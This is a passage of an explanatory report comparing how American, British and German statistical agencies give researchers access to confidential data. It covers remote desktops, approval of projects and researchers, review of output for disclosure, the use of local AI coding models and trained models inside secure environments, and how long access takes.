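This is why the FDZ treats results that use sensitive variables as provisional. It recommends that researchers regularly check important steps by running the same program through JoSuA, its remote execution system, which uses the other set of folders. Researchers may use what they see on the remote desktop only to develop their programs. Any other use is a breach of contract, and any results they want to publish must come from JoSuA.

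Researchers don't need to rewrite their programs, because the FDZ's templates automatically select the right folder. But the FDZ doesn't synchronise the two sets, and JoSuA can't read data files that a researcher has created on the remote desktop. If her program took two days to build a file of work histories, she has to build it again in JoSuA.

For many projects this is a good compromise. Most of the work in a data project is finding errors, building variables and getting programs to run, and slightly altered records are good enough for that. If a project uses no sensitive variables, the two sets of data are identical. People who study small areas gain least, because the FDZ has changed the details they care about. They can still see the less altered version by visiting a site.

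The FDZ gives remote desktop users more heavily anonymised data, as it does researchers at its North American and British sites. But the Census Bureau lets users log in from home to the same project space they would use in the room, so it depends more heavily on their honesty.

### A terminal that the agency controls

Agencies can also control the computer itself. France's CASD provides a dedicated terminal that checks the user's fingerprint, which is harder to share with a colleague than a password. A single-purpose terminal also avoids many of the risks of a home computer that the family uses to play games and open e-mail attachments.

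At least one American agency has done something similar. A June 2024 application in the federal government's SAP Portal for tax files from the statistics division of the Internal Revenue Service lists the forms of access as an "IRS-issued Laptop" or work on the agency's premises. The Census Bureau, by contrast, lets remote users connect from their own computers.

Dedicated equipment costs money, and somebody has to deliver, repair and replace it. A fingerprint reader shows who logged in, but it can't stop that researcher from showing the screen to a friend or photographing it. Britain's portable SafePack would address this by putting a camera in the home. The camera would restore more of the room's protection than a fingerprint reader does, but some researchers may not want one in their house.

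### Is remote access as safe as a room?

The best argument that a remote desktop is as safe as a secure room is that the file stays on the server whether the researcher works in an FSRDC or at home. Losing an entire file is what agencies worry about most. The approved researchers, activity logs and checks on results are also the same. A remote desktop is much safer than a licensed copy on a university computer, which a careless user can lose or a thief can steal.

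Another argument is that inconvenient security can backfire. Arenas and colleagues warn of "workaround breach", in which well-meaning researchers get around controls to make their work easier, for example by copying a dataset to their own device. They argue that treating data as more sensitive than they are makes this more likely. Their point applies best to institutions whose researchers already have the data and can choose where to keep them. An FSRDC user has no copy to put on her laptop. She might still be tempted to photograph a table to avoid another long drive to the room. Home access would remove that temptation, but it would also make the photograph easier to take.

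Agencies don't treat home access and the secure room as equal. The Census Bureau won't let anyone start at home, six of its partners don't allow home access at all, and the FDZ alters the data. Some of this may reflect legal agreements or habit rather than a measured difference in risk. The bureau also decided to allow most tax records to be used at home. If that decision still stands, it suggests that the bureau considers the extra risk acceptable even for data with especially strict legal protection.

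Remote access also gives outsiders more to attack. The agency has to run systems that accept connections from computers and home networks it doesn't manage. Attackers targeted the Census Bureau's remote-access servers in 2020. The FSRDCs also depend on a network connection, but the bureau supplies the terminals and knows where they are.

For a careful researcher with a malware-free computer and a door that closes, working at home is probably almost as safe as working in the room. The difference is larger for a careless or dishonest researcher, because the home has no camera and no colleagues who might notice a problem. An agency is also less likely to find out if someone photographs the screen at home, so a report of no breaches is weaker evidence of safety for home access than for a room.

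## How projects and researchers are approved

Suppose an economist at an American university wants to know what happens to nearby businesses after a large factory closes. She needs the Longitudinal Business Database, the confidential file that Bloom and colleagues used to study competition from China. Before she can use it, the Census Bureau has to approve her project and then her as a researcher.

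### From the first conversation to a decision

A researcher begins with the administrator of the centre where she wants to work. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *FSRDC Research Proposal Guidelines* (2026), the administrator will probably ask for a two- or three-page overview of her research questions, datasets, methods and planned results. The two discuss whether the project is feasible and what the bureau would gain from it. The bureau expects the proposal to go through several drafts at this stage. The centre's executive director must also agree to let the team use the room before she submits anything.

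She then applies through the Standard Application Process (SAP), an online catalogue and application form for the data of 16 federal statistical agencies and units. Congress called for it in the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018. Each agency reviews requests for its own data, but an interruption to the shared portal affects all of them. Before the portal moved to a new site in June 2026, the SAP newsletter's *A New SAP Portal is Coming!* (2026) announced a freeze of about three weeks in which nobody could start an application and no agency could issue a decision.

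On the form, the economist lists every dataset and year she needs and explains why public data won't do. She writes out the equations she plans to estimate and says which file each variable will come from. The bureau tells applicants to write for a competent social scientist outside their specialty, and warns that a proposal written for a grant usually needs major changes.

She also has to describe the results she hopes to take out. The bureau mainly releases estimates from statistical models, and it sends people who want many tables to a separate service that produces them to order. Results for small areas need particular care, so if her factories closed in 20 counties, she should add up their populations and compare the total with the populations of the smallest states. A study of one county with one shipyard would probably fail this check, so she would do better to pool closures from across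 the country.

According to the U.S. Census Bureau, at least two subject experts and its Policy Coordination Office review the finished proposal, while other staff check the risk of disclosure and whether the data are available. They apply seven criteria. The project must have a statistical purpose, comply with the law and with the bureau's agreements with data suppliers, and benefit the bureau's programmes. It must also protect respondents' identities, need restricted data, be feasible, and support the bureau's ability to maintain public trust. Some suppliers then do their own review. The Internal Revenue Service must also review the economist's proposal because her file contains federal tax information.

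### Why a project has to benefit the Census Bureau

The benefit requirement comes from Title 13, the law that lets the bureau admit outsiders. It allows the bureau to use temporary staff "to assist the Bureau in performing the work authorized by this title", provided they swear to keep the data confidential. The economist legally counts as temporary staff, so the bureau can't admit her just because her question is interesting.

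The bureau recognises thirteen kinds of benefit. Projects with tax information can use only nine of them. The examples below come from the bureau's guidelines.

| Benefit | Example | Open to projects with tax data? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating the bureau's concepts and practices | Testing new questions about grandparents who raise children | No |
| Making data more useful for studying public programmes | Using family details and county of residence to study Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes | No |
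| Improving the quality of data | Comparing similar measures from two independent sources | Yes |
| Improving business and address lists and classifications | Finding errors in industry or location codes | Yes |
| Identifying further data needs | Working out which details to collect about the materials that firms buy | Yes |
| Describing the population | Producing estimates that the bureau hasn't published | Yes |

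Every proposal has to show that its "predominant purpose" is likely to benefit the bureau's programmes. The last benefit in the table makes this test much easier for academics whose main aim is to publish a paper, because new estimates about people or firms count as a benefit in themselves. Most FSRDC proposals claim this benefit. A project on household data without tax information needs only one benefit, so the research paper can largely satisfy the requirement.

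The test is stricter for projects that use tax data. Such a project needs at least two benefits, and the tax authority must be satisfied that its predominant purpose is to contribute to the bureau's censuses and surveys. The second benefit is usually an exercise that helps the bureau plan or process a survey. The economist might compare a public list of factory closures with the bureau's business register to see how often the register misses a closure or records it in the wrong year. In a similar example from the bureau, researchers compared the register with outside records of mergers and documented the mismatches for its staff. The comparison would add relatively little work for the economist, because she has to identify the closures for her own study anyway.

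The bureau expects a researcher to deliver what she promises. Her timeline must link each task to a benefit and leave at least three months at the end for the final reports. Every project must produce at least one paper for the bureau's working paper series and at least one technical report documenting its files, programs and findings.

### Topics the bureau may refuse

The law allows census records to be used only for statistics, so the economist can't use them to help a regulator build a case or a company choose a location. The bureau also tells applicants to avoid any analysis that others could perceive as regulatory or commercial, and expects proposals not to make specific policy recommendations. She may propose to measure how many shops close after the factory does, but she shouldn't set out to show that the county ought to subsidise them.

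In its February 2026 guidelines, the U.S. Census Bureau also prohibits projects from bringing in data that reveal an individual's party affiliation or allow someone to infer it, such as party registration or political contributions. A researcher can't, for example, link business owners to their campaign donations to study whether politics affects whom they hire. The ban concerns individuals, so county election results may still be acceptable. The bureau doesn't explain the rule, but people might well be less willing to answer a census if they thought the government was combining their answers with data on their politics.

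The bureau also says that it "may not approve" proposals on sensitive topics or populations, but it doesn't define "sensitive." It tells applicants to consult an administrator early if their topic may be sensitive.

### When the data holder judges the research

The Census Bureau has good reasons to judge proposals itself. Its staff know which variables have many missing values and which files researchers can link, and they would be accountable for a leak. The benefit requirement also gives a cautious agency something in return for the risk.

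The list of benefits gives some protection against the risk that the bureau might block research that embarrasses it, since finding mistakes in the bureau's data is one of the clearest ways for a project to qualify. The sample timeline in the bureau's guidelines includes a report on how far the data overstate imports at ports. However, the public may not see the details, because technical reports generally haven't gone through disclosure review and the bureau keeps them in a secure location for its staff and authorised researchers.

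Research on politically sensitive subjects has less protection. The terms "sensitive" and "public trust" are broad enough for reviewers to reject a sound study because of how people might react to it, and reviewers could apply them differently after a change of leadership. A researcher may also never apply if an administrator warns her that her topic is unlikely to pass, so a high approval rate would be weak evidence that the bureau is open to research on sensitive subjects.

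### Special Sworn Status

The economist can apply for Special Sworn Status only after the bureau has approved the project, because the bureau requires applicants to show that they need it.

The application has three phases, according to the U.S. Census Bureau. Applicants first complete training and paperwork, including fingerprints and a notarised document. They then fill in an online background check form covering where they have lived, studied, worked and travelled, and name people who can vouch for them. The last phase is an interview. The bureau does the initial review, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which carries out background checks for the federal government, does the final one. Applicants who pass take the oath of confidentiality.

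Foreign nationals can apply, although their applications need extra processing. All applicants, including US citizens, must have an American institutional affiliation and must have lived in the United States for at least 36 of the past 60 months. An American who returns after 24 consecutive months at a British university still meets the residence requirement, with exactly 36 months at home. If she stays away for 25 months, she has only 35. Each month she then spends at home pushes an earlier month at home out of the five-year window, so she doesn't reach 36 until she has been back for three years.

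If a researcher works abroad for three months or more, the bureau suspends her status when she leaves, and she has to reapply when she comes back.

A proposal can include collaborators who will never enter a centre. They don't need the status, but they can see only results that the bureau has cleared. This is awkward for doctoral students, who may need to discuss unfinished work with their supervisors. The bureau asks students to name their main supervisor as co-principal investigator and recommends that the supervisor apply for the status too.

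### How the three systems differ

Britain and Germany approve much the same kind of research on different legal grounds.

| | Who decides | Main test | Appeal against refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSRDCs | The Census Bureau for its own data, plus the tax authority if the project uses tax information | Benefit to the bureau's programmes | Required by law, but absent from the bureau's instructions to applicants |
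| SRS | The UK Statistics Authority, with the consent of whoever owns the data | The public good | Yes, on procedure only |
| FDZ | The FDZ, on behalf of the federal labour ministry | Non-commercial research on work and the labour market | None in the FDZ's instructions |

### Britain accredits people and projects separately

The Digital Economy Act 2017 lets public authorities share de-identified data for research in the public interest. The UK Statistics Authority, the statutory body that oversees official statistics, must accredit the researcher, the project and the secure environment. An older law covers some of ONS's own data, but the Authority now applies the same standards under both laws.

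To become accredited researchers, applicants need a degree with substantial mathematics or statistics content, or at least three years' experience of quantitative research. ONS also requires them to take a course on data security and safe results, pass a test and sign a declaration. The Authority then publishes their names on a register unless it accepts a reason to leave a name off. Full accreditation lasts five years. An applicant without the required degree or experience can get provisional accreditation for three years if a fully accredited colleague at the same organisation supervises them and accepts responsibility for any breach.

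These conditions have little in common with those for Special Sworn Status. British applicants have to show that they can do statistics and know the rules, whereas American applicants undergo a background investigation. The British criteria set no minimum period of residence. Researchers keep their accreditation when they move to another project, but the Authority has to approve each new project.

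The project must serve the public good in at least one of six ways. It can provide evidence for public policy, for public services, or for decisions likely to bring significant benefits to the economy, society or people's quality of life. It can also extend knowledge of social or economic trends, improve existing research, or check and challenge earlier work, which the UK Government's published criteria expressly say includes official statistics. The study of factory closures would easily qualify, and its value for policy, which the economist had to present cautiously in the United States, would count in its favour.

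Researchers must also make their results openly available, and the project must pass an ethical review. According to ONS, staff check whether an SRS project is feasible, the Centre for Applied Data Ethics assesses its ethics, and the data owner has to agree. The Authority then accredits the project for up to five years.

### How independent the British decision is

ONS is the executive office of the UK Statistics Authority, so for ONS data the accrediting body and the data holder belong to the same organisation. The Research Accreditation Panel is meant to provide independent oversight. Under the terms of reference in the Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel* (2026), it has an independent chair, at least six other independent members, at least three representatives of data providers and a senior representative of the National Statistician. The National Statistician appoints the chair.

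The secure environment checks most applications against a standard tool that the panel has approved, the Authority accredits those that comply, and the panel audits the results. The panel decides an application itself when it needs independent advice, for instance because the research carries additional risk. At least four members must take part in a decision, including at least one independent member. When the panel considers an application by correspondence, every member assigned to it must approve.

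"Independent" mostly means independent of government. Chris Dibben, the director of the SafePod Network, is one of the independent members, so he oversees a system that sends researchers to the network's booths. Members must declare such interests and step aside where there is a conflict. People who know the field well often have some connection to it, so the panel would lose expertise by excluding them all.

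According to the UK Statistics Authority's *Accessing Data via the Research Accreditation Framework*, the use of data under the 2017 act is always at the data owner's discretion. A government department could therefore refuse to share records for a study that met every published criterion. The British system resembles the American one in this respect. In Britain, the owner should normally have agreed before the panel considers a project, so a department can stop a study before the panel reviews it.

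### Two application services and a proposed revision

Until April 2025, researchers applied for researcher and project accreditation through one online service. ONS then replaced it with two, according to ADR UK's *Office for National Statistics Research Accreditation Service has now closed* (2025). The People and Projects Service accredits researchers, and the Project Accreditation Service for the SRS handles projects that will run there. Neither was available between April 4, when the old service closed, and April 29, so nobody could start an application or request a change to a live project during that time.

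The People and Projects Service was originally part of the Integrated Data Service, a newer platform that ONS ran alongside the SRS. By July 2025 the platform had stopped taking new applications for external research, according to ADR UK's *ONS shares an update on the future of the Secure Research Service* (2025), and its website closed that October. ONS kept the accreditation service, so a researcher who wants to use the SRS now applies to one service for her own approval and to another for her project's, and she can do both at the same time.

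The rules may change. The UK Statistics Authority's consultation *Digital Economy Act 2017* (2026), which closed on October 23, proposed accepting two years' research experience instead of three and a wider range of degrees, including those with training in mixed methods. It also proposed stating explicitly that researchers must be physically in the UK when they use the data, and requiring secure environments to take steps against people who disguise their location. In exceptional cases, researchers could delay publication or leave out details if full disclosure would undermine the public benefit, but the Authority would have to publish the reason. The consultation proposed no change to the public-good test.

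The UK Statistics Authority says it had accredited more than 6,400 researchers and nearly 1,300 projects under the act, in 12 secure environments, by the time the consultation opened.

### Germany approves a topic and signs a contract

According to the IAB's *Data access for external users*, the FDZ provides data only for non-commercial research on work and the labour market. It approves projects on behalf of the Federal Ministry of Labour and Social Affairs and consults the ministry about individual cases if necessary.

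Applicants fill in a form and e-mail it to the FDZ as a Word document. They must describe the project in non-technical language, show how it relates to the labour market and justify the data they request (Dummert 2026, *Meet-the-Data kompakt*). Those who want to use the remote desktop must also explain how their institution will keep the data secure. The FDZ checks the request against a provision of the German Social Code.

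The study of factory closures would fit if it looked at what happened to the workers. A study that used the same records of homes and workplaces to estimate pollution from commuting would be harder to get approved, however useful the answer, because the applicant would need to show what it added to knowledge about work. But a German applicant doesn't have to do anything for the FDZ's own programmes, so she can spend all her time on her question.

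After approving the request, the FDZ signs a contract with the researcher's institution. The contract names the people who may use the data, and each of them commits to following the rules. The IAB FDZ's listed requirements do not include a background investigation or a minimum period of residence. It relies instead on the institution's legal responsibility and, for some locations, on altered data.

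Students can use the data for a final thesis, but the professor's department has to apply, and at least one of its employees must be a named user. A project can add people, data or time by amending the contract. If the research moves to another institution or changes its subject, it needs a new application.

The FDZ's narrow remit reflects German law, which gives researchers no general route to official records. The Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft, the country's main research funder, complained in a Lobbyregister entry on a planned research data law, *Erarbeitung eines Forschungsdatengesetzes* (2026), that fragmented rules and laborious procedures make public data hard to use and link.

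### What a rejected applicant can do

Britain has the clearest appeal procedure. An applicant has 28 working days to appeal against a decision by the Research Accreditation Panel, and must show that the panel didn't follow its procedures or that some other serious irregularity occurred. Disagreement with the panel's view of the research's value isn't grounds for appeal. The body that hears the appeal includes the panel's chair, another panel member and the chair of the National Statistician's data ethics committee, and its decision is final. The UK Statistics Authority also undertakes to publish a summary of rejected applications and the panel's reasons, which may help later applicants more than the appeal procedure does.

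The appeal covers the panel's own process, so it probably wouldn't help someone whose project failed because a department refused to share its data.

In the United States, the 2018 act requires the common application process to let researchers appeal an agency's refusal. The Census Bureau's proposal guidelines and application page include no instructions for doing so. A researcher who gave up after talking to an administrator would have no decision to appeal.

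The FDZ's application instructions don't mention appeals either. Its contracts fall under German administrative procedure law, so a rejected applicant could presumably challenge the refusal in an administrative court. Most researchers would find it easier to revise their explanation of how the project relates to the labour market and apply again.

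## Working inside: software, incoming data and released results

Once the economist studying factory closures has her badge, she can start work on the Longitudinal Business Database. She has much the same statistical software as at her university, but Census Bureau staff have to load every file she brings in and check every result she takes out.

### Software and shared folders

The Census Bureau supplies Stata, SAS, R, Python, MATLAB, Mathematica and a few more specialised programs. Each project gets storage based on the size of its approved datasets. Researchers can queue long jobs to run unattended on the servers.

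Researchers can't look up error messages online, so the bureau keeps software manuals, survey forms and data documentation on an internal website. It has also set up a code library where researchers share programs for common tasks such as merging datasets. Contributing is optional, but anyone who uses the code must cite the project it came from.

She and a co-author at another centre can discuss unreleased numbers in the project's chat program but not on the phone, because the lines aren't secure. The FSRDC's *Disclosure Avoidance Review Procedures* (2024) suggests that, on a call, both researchers open the same table and one direct the other to, say, column 2, row 5.

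A researcher can't move files between projects herself. If she wants to reuse a program, her administrator and a second employee check that it contains no data, and staff then copy it across. The bureau will copy a dataset only if the receiving project has approval for all the same data and years.

### Bringing in code and data

The economist wrote some of her programs at home. She makes sure that they contain no data, then e-mails them to her administrator with a form.

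She also has a public list of factory closures that she wants to compare with the bureau's business register. To bring it in, she fills in a different form, which the project's principal investigator has to sign. If the file is small and public, she can attach it to the e-mail. If it is confidential, belongs to someone else or is larger than 25 megabytes, the administrator sends her a secure upload link. For a list that belongs to a company, she also needs proof of purchase or an agreement signed by the owner. Staff then move the file to the servers.

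Bringing in an outside list is easiest if the researcher named it in her original proposal. Otherwise the bureau has to approve it first, and she must explain how she'll use it, whether she'll link it to other records and which of the promised benefits it supports. A new file can make people or firms easier to identify, which is why the FDZ keeps a project's data products apart. It can also change the project into something other than what was approved.

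### Linking people without their names

Suppose a colleague wants to know what happened to the workers. He has a state agency's list of people who retrained after a closure, with their names, addresses, dates of birth and Social Security numbers. He needs those details to find the same people in the bureau's surveys, but he isn't supposed to see them next to the survey answers.

The Census Bureau replaces the identifying details in incoming files with a code, the Protected Identification Key. According to the bureau's *Data Ingest and Linkage* (2021), only a small staff can open a newly arrived file. They work in a secured area on a separate group of computers, and check that the file contains exactly what the legal agreement allows. A linkage team then compares the identifying details with a reference file that the bureau built from censuses, surveys and other federal records. Everyone in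 the reference file already has a key. When the team finds a match, it adds that person's key to the new file and removes the identifying details.

A worker named Maria Lopez might become 004172 in the retraining file. She has the same number in a survey she once answered, so the colleague can link her two records without learning who she is. For the bureau's own surveys, these keys may come in a separate file called a crosswalk. Researchers request crosswalks, such as NSF's *BOC Consolidated PIK Crosswalk Current Population Survey (CPS)*, from the common application catalogue like any other dataset.

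The matching is probabilistic, according to the Census Bureau's *Record Linkage and the Person Identification Validation System (PVS)*. The system estimates how likely two records are to belong to the same person, so a misspelt name needn't prevent a match. But some records get no key. *Non-Random Assignment of Individual Identifiers and Selection into Linked Data* (2026), a bureau working paper, found that the keys are generally accurate but that the missing ones can bias a study. If workers who moved away after the closure were harder to match, for example, the linked file would overrepresent those who stayed. If the movers had also found better jobs, the colleague would overestimate the harm the closure did.

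### The evidence behind a regression table

The economist first finds that shops within five miles of a closed factory lost more jobs than shops farther away. She wants to take out a table with the size of the difference, its standard error and the number of firms.

She first has to count the firms in the whole sample, then those with shops near a closure and those with shops farther away. She counts firms rather than shops because a chain with 40 branches would look like 40 observations but is only one company. The counts must cover exactly the observations that the model used, which is easy to get wrong because statistical programs often drop rows with missing values automatically. If she controls for other categories, such as industry, but leaves those estimates out of the table, she doesn't need counts for them.

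With business data, the researcher must also show that no firm dominates the figures. The main test for data from 1992 onwards is the p-percent rule. Under the Census Bureau's definition, a total reveals too much if the second-largest firm could use it to estimate the largest firm's figure to within p percent. The second-largest firm can make the closest estimate because subtracting its own figure from the total leaves the least to guess.

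The real value of p is secret. Here are two invented totals, with p set at 10:

| Jobs | Total A | Total B |
|---|---|---|
| Largest firm | 600 | 600 |
| Second-largest firm | 350 | 350 |
| All other firms | 50 | 90 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,040 |
| Total minus the second firm's own jobs | 650 | 690 |
| How far this is above the true 600 | 8.3% | 15% |
| Decision | Withhold | Passes this test |

A quicker way to get the same answer is to add up the other firms' jobs and check whether the sum reaches p percent of the largest firm's jobs. The other firms have 50 jobs in total A, which is less than 10% of 600, and 90 in total B.

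The example also suggests why p is secret. If the second-largest firm sees total B but doesn't know p, it can tell only that its rival has at most 690 jobs. If it knows that p is 10, it can infer from the total's release that the other firms together have at least a tenth as many jobs as the rival. The rival can therefore have at most 690 divided by 1.1, or 627 jobs, which is much closer to the true figure.

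### From the project folder to her inbox

The economist makes a folder labelled with the date. One part holds only the table she wants released. The other holds the counts, the tests for dominant firms, the programs that produced the table, and a file showing that she rounded the numbers correctly. She adds a memo that describes the table and its samples and explains how the table fits the project's promised benefits. The principal investigator must agree to the request.

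The economist's administrator checks that the request is complete and that the table is safe to release, and may ask for changes. Once the administrator approves the request, it goes to a disclosure avoidance officer at headquarters. The economist mustn't edit the files during review, or the bureau will treat them as a new request.

The officer can approve most tables alone. If a table has an unusual format or is based on a small sample, the officer takes it to the Disclosure Review Board, which meets on Mondays and needs the papers by noon on the Wednesday before. The economist then has to explain why she needs the output without changes, in terms someone outside her field can follow.

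The bureau e-mails approved files to the researcher, typically after at least six weeks. The message includes an approval number, which she has to print in her paper with a disclaimer that the views are her own. The bureau reviews the results only for confidentiality and doesn't check whether they are correct.

If her project also used another agency's data, that agency has to review the table too, even if the table uses none of its records.

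### A faster route for signs and programs

For a conference, the economist may only need to say that shops near closures did worse and that chance is an unlikely explanation. She can request only the sign of the estimate and whether it is statistically significant. Such a request usually takes about a week, and the officer normally needs only the total number of firms in the sample.

The FSRDC's *Disclosure Avoidance Methods* (2023) allows a researcher to describe an effect as "positive and statistically significant" without the full review. Saying that the effect is large, or that two sets of results are similar, requires the full review because both statements give information about the size of the numbers.

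Programs take about a week to review, although a large package of code for a journal can take several. They must not reveal anything the researcher learned from the data. A line that selects incomes above 100,000 is usually acceptable, but a cutoff of 104,326 looks as if it came from the records. A list of county codes may reveal which counties a survey covered. Comments can also reveal information, for example a note that only a few observations were dropped at some step.

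### Why early releases limit later ones

The bureau strongly discourages researchers from taking out results that they don't intend to publish, mainly because someone can subtract one release from another.

Suppose the economist releases a table in which 500 firms have an average of 20 jobs. She then discovers that two of the firms don't belong in the sample, and without them the average is 19. The 500 firms had 10,000 jobs and the remaining 498 have 9,462, so anyone with the exact figures could work out that the two dropped firms had 538 jobs between them.

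The bureau calls those two firms an implicit sample. Although she never asked to publish anything about them, they have to pass the same tests as a group she chose. They fail because the minimum is three firms, even for national figures. Rounding would make the subtraction less exact, since she would report both samples as 500 firms, but she would still have to meet the minimum.

So she may be unable to release the corrected average, even though she has already released the wrong one. If she had kept the first version in the room, nobody could have subtracted one average from the other. She could also have released only the sign, which usually doesn't cause this problem later.

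The second reason is the number of estimates. Each estimate narrows down what the underlying records could be, which is how the bureau's own researchers rebuilt records from the 2010 census tables. Under the 2023 rules, an officer can approve no more than 5,000 estimates from the same or closely related samples. The sample must also contain at least 30 firms or people for every estimate, so a sample of 3,000 firms reaches the limit at 100 estimates. The board decides on requests that exceed either limit. An estimate that she corrects and releases again counts twice, and splitting a request into smaller ones doesn't avoid the limits because the bureau keeps a running total.

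This is awkward for academic work, which depends on showing early results to colleagues and then changing them. If a referee asks for a slightly different sample, the economist may no longer be able to release the new results.

### JoSuA and other systems

JoSuA is the remote execution system of the FDZ at the IAB. A researcher can write and test her program at home before uploading it, because the FDZ publishes test data for all its products, according to its *Manuals for Remote Data Access and On-Site Use at the FDZ*.

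JoSuA has two modes. Researchers develop their analysis in "internal use" mode. Results usually come back within minutes, or within hours when the system is busy, which suggests that software does most of the checking. Each project directory can run up to nine jobs a day. When researchers want results for a talk or a paper, they switch to "presentation/publication" mode, which allows only eight jobs a month.

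A researcher may not pass on anything from JoSuA's internal mode that the FDZ at the IAB hasn't approved. According to the FDZ's *How to use JoSuA*, even sending such a result to the FDZ's own staff with a question would break her contract. She should send them the job number instead, so they can look up the result.

A German researcher can therefore see a preliminary regression table in her own office on the day she writes the program, while the American economist has to go to the room or qualify for home access. But the American can look at the records when a result seems odd. The FDZ also takes a risk that the Census Bureau avoids, because output that may have had only a quick check is on the researcher's computer, and only a contract stops her from sharing it.

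JoSuA accepts only program files. A researcher who wants to add outside data, such as regional unemployment rates, has to send them to the FDZ separately with a description of the variables and their sources. The data must be aggregated, so she can't add her own individual-level data this way.

Sweden leaves much more to the user. According to Statistics Sweden's *MONA user guide* (2026), researchers on its remote desktop upload their own files, which arrive after a review that may take a few minutes. They can add their own microdata if the project needs them. They also export their own results, but may never download microdata. Statistics Sweden can allow this partly because the university or agency that receives the data is legally responsible for them.

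In Britain, ONS has simplified its checks by adopting a single level of clearance for all results from the SRS, according to ADR UK's *New process at the ONS aims to speed up output clearance*. ONS hoped the change would make the service faster and more flexible.

### The Commerce Department's ban on noise

On June 4, 2026, the US Department of Commerce, which includes the Census Bureau, banned adding random changes, or noise, to published statistics, one of the main ways of protecting them. The department's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) requires the bureau to make its figures less detailed instead, for example by rounding or grouping, and allows it to withhold figures only as a last resort.

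Researchers had reason to worry about a ban on noise. The order covers statistics that the bureau disseminates, including those its staff produce from Title 13 data, and outside researchers legally count as temporary staff. The bureau often requires noise in FSRDC results about places with fewer people than the smallest state, so a ban could have kept some local studies from being published.

The Census Bureau has since clarified, in *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (August 2026), that an outside researcher's report from an FSRDC doesn't count as something the bureau disseminates. The researcher may use other methods, including noise, with a disclaimer that the views are her own. FSRDC researchers already had to print that disclaimer, so the order doesn't directly change how they release results. It would have made little difference to most of them anyway, because the usual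 FSRDC methods are rounding and minimum counts, which the order allows.

The Census Bureau's explanation covers only its own products, but the order also applies to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which supplies data through the FSRDCs. The Census Bureau was still writing detailed guidelines in August. Its plan for carrying out the order was on an advisory committee's agenda for September 17, according to the Census State Data Centers (2026).

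The order could still affect the centres indirectly. The bureau expects to publish less detail about small areas and groups. It is looking for a new way to protect County Business Patterns, the public series that was too coarse for the study of Chinese competition. If the public tables become even coarser, more researchers may need the confidential files.

### AI assistants for writing code

No AI assistant appears on the FSRDC software list, last revised in September 2025. Researchers can't use an online one either, because they have no internet access and would be sending confidential details to an outside company's computers.

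A language model that runs on the agency's own servers would avoid both problems. Mack Nixon of University College London and colleagues tested whether such models are good enough, and described the test in a guest article for DARE UK, a British programme for secure research environments. They used models that anyone can download and run on an ordinary computer. The models had to prepare data from Next Steps, a survey that has followed the same people from age 14 to 32. Experienced researchers had already written thousands of lines of code to build 102 variables from the raw answers, and the team could compare the models' work with theirs.

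The best models completed the tasks up to 87.9% of the time, which would save a lot of work but still leaves about one task in eight wrong. They had most trouble with tasks that involved many variables or complicated descriptions. Smaller models were more likely to make silent errors, where the program runs normally but produces wrong values. A disclosure officer wouldn't be looking for these errors, so the researcher would have to find them, which would reduce the time saved.

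Nixon and colleagues want providers to install local models inside their systems. An agency could probably get better results than those in the test, because its servers can run larger models than a desktop computer can.

Some providers have become stricter about models that researchers bring in. The clearest written rules come from British services for health and population research, not from the statistical agencies. UK LLC links long-running population studies to other records. Its December 2025 policy let researchers ask to bring in a model but banned taking one out (UK LLC, 2025). By May 2026, it had banned both (UK LLC, 2026). Researchers can still use AI methods inside the environment if these are ethically approved and safe, but they may not import a pre-trained model or its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

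Andy Boyd, one of Nixon's co-authors, works at UK LLC. The two roles are compatible because a provider can choose and inspect one model for everybody far more easily than it can inspect whatever each project brings.

### Taking out a trained model

A researcher may also want to train a model on the confidential records and take it away, perhaps so that hospitals can predict which patients will fall ill. Such a model is much harder to approve for release than a regression table. *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* treats these models as a different kind of disclosure risk because of their nature and scale, and concludes that checking them still requires specialists.

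An officer can count the firms behind each number in the economist's table, but can't do the same for a neural network, which may have millions of numbers, none of which describes a particular group. The network can also memorise individual records during training. The risk is more obvious with some simpler methods, such as support vector machines, which normally store some of their training records in the finished model. Whoever receives the model may therefore receive those records too.

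Providers handle trained models differently. OpenSAFELY, which lets researchers run studies on English health records, avoids the problem by not supporting machine learning. Its *permitted methods policy* rules out neural networks, random forests, large language models and even k-means clustering, a standard way of sorting records into groups. HIC, a health data service at the University of Dundee, has a process for releasing trained models. According to HIC's *Disclosure control of AI/ML models*, it asks about them when a project starts and may have the researcher fill in a special form. It also assesses incoming models, since a model trained elsewhere could contain someone else's personal data.

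The Census Bureau's 2023 rules for FSRDC results are about estimates and the samples behind them, so they fit large models badly. If the bureau counted each model parameter as an estimate, even a small neural network with a million parameters would far exceed the 5,000 estimates that an officer can approve, whatever the sample size. The officer would presumably send such a request to the Disclosure Review Board.

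## How long access takes

An economist who wants to study factory closures will probably wait most of a year between applying and receiving her first table, and she will spend only a small part of that time on research.

### From application to first table

The U.S. Census Bureau tells new researchers that it decides on an application within 12 weeks of receiving it, that Special Sworn Status then takes at least three to four months, and that cleared results arrive about six weeks after the researcher produces them. These stages add up to 31 to 35 weeks, not counting the time spent drafting the proposal and doing the analysis. The total could be shorter because 12 weeks is a maximum, or longer because three to four months is a minimum.

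The economist's review may take twice as long, because both the Census Bureau and the Internal Revenue Service must approve any use of the Longitudinal Business Database. Federal policy allows 12 weeks when one agency decides and 24 weeks when several do. It sets no limit if a body outside the 16 participating agencies has to agree, such as a state that supplied its welfare records. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), which manages the common application portal, explains these limits in *How long does it take to review an application?* and uses this database as an example of a 24-week case.

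Reviews usually take less time than the limits allow. According to NCSES's *Standard Application Process Annual Report for 2025* (2026), reviews in 2025 took an average of 53 days for applications to one agency and 129 days for applications to several. From December 2022 to December 2025, applications that needed outside approval took an average of 196 days. The totals below add 13 to 17 weeks for sworn status and six weeks for the release of results.

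| Who must approve | Longest review allowed | Average review | Total with the longest review | Total with an average review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agency | 12 weeks | 8 weeks | 31–35 weeks | 27–31 weeks |
| Several agencies | 24 weeks | 18 weeks | 43–47 weeks | 37–41 weeks |
| An outside body | No limit | 28 weeks | No limit | 47–51 weeks |

The averages cover all 16 agencies, some of which don't use the FSRDCs, so these totals are rough. If the economist applies in early January and her review takes the average time, she'll have a decision in mid-May and can start work between mid-August and mid-September. If she then needs three months to produce her first table, she'll receive it between late December and late January.

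### Which stages can overlap

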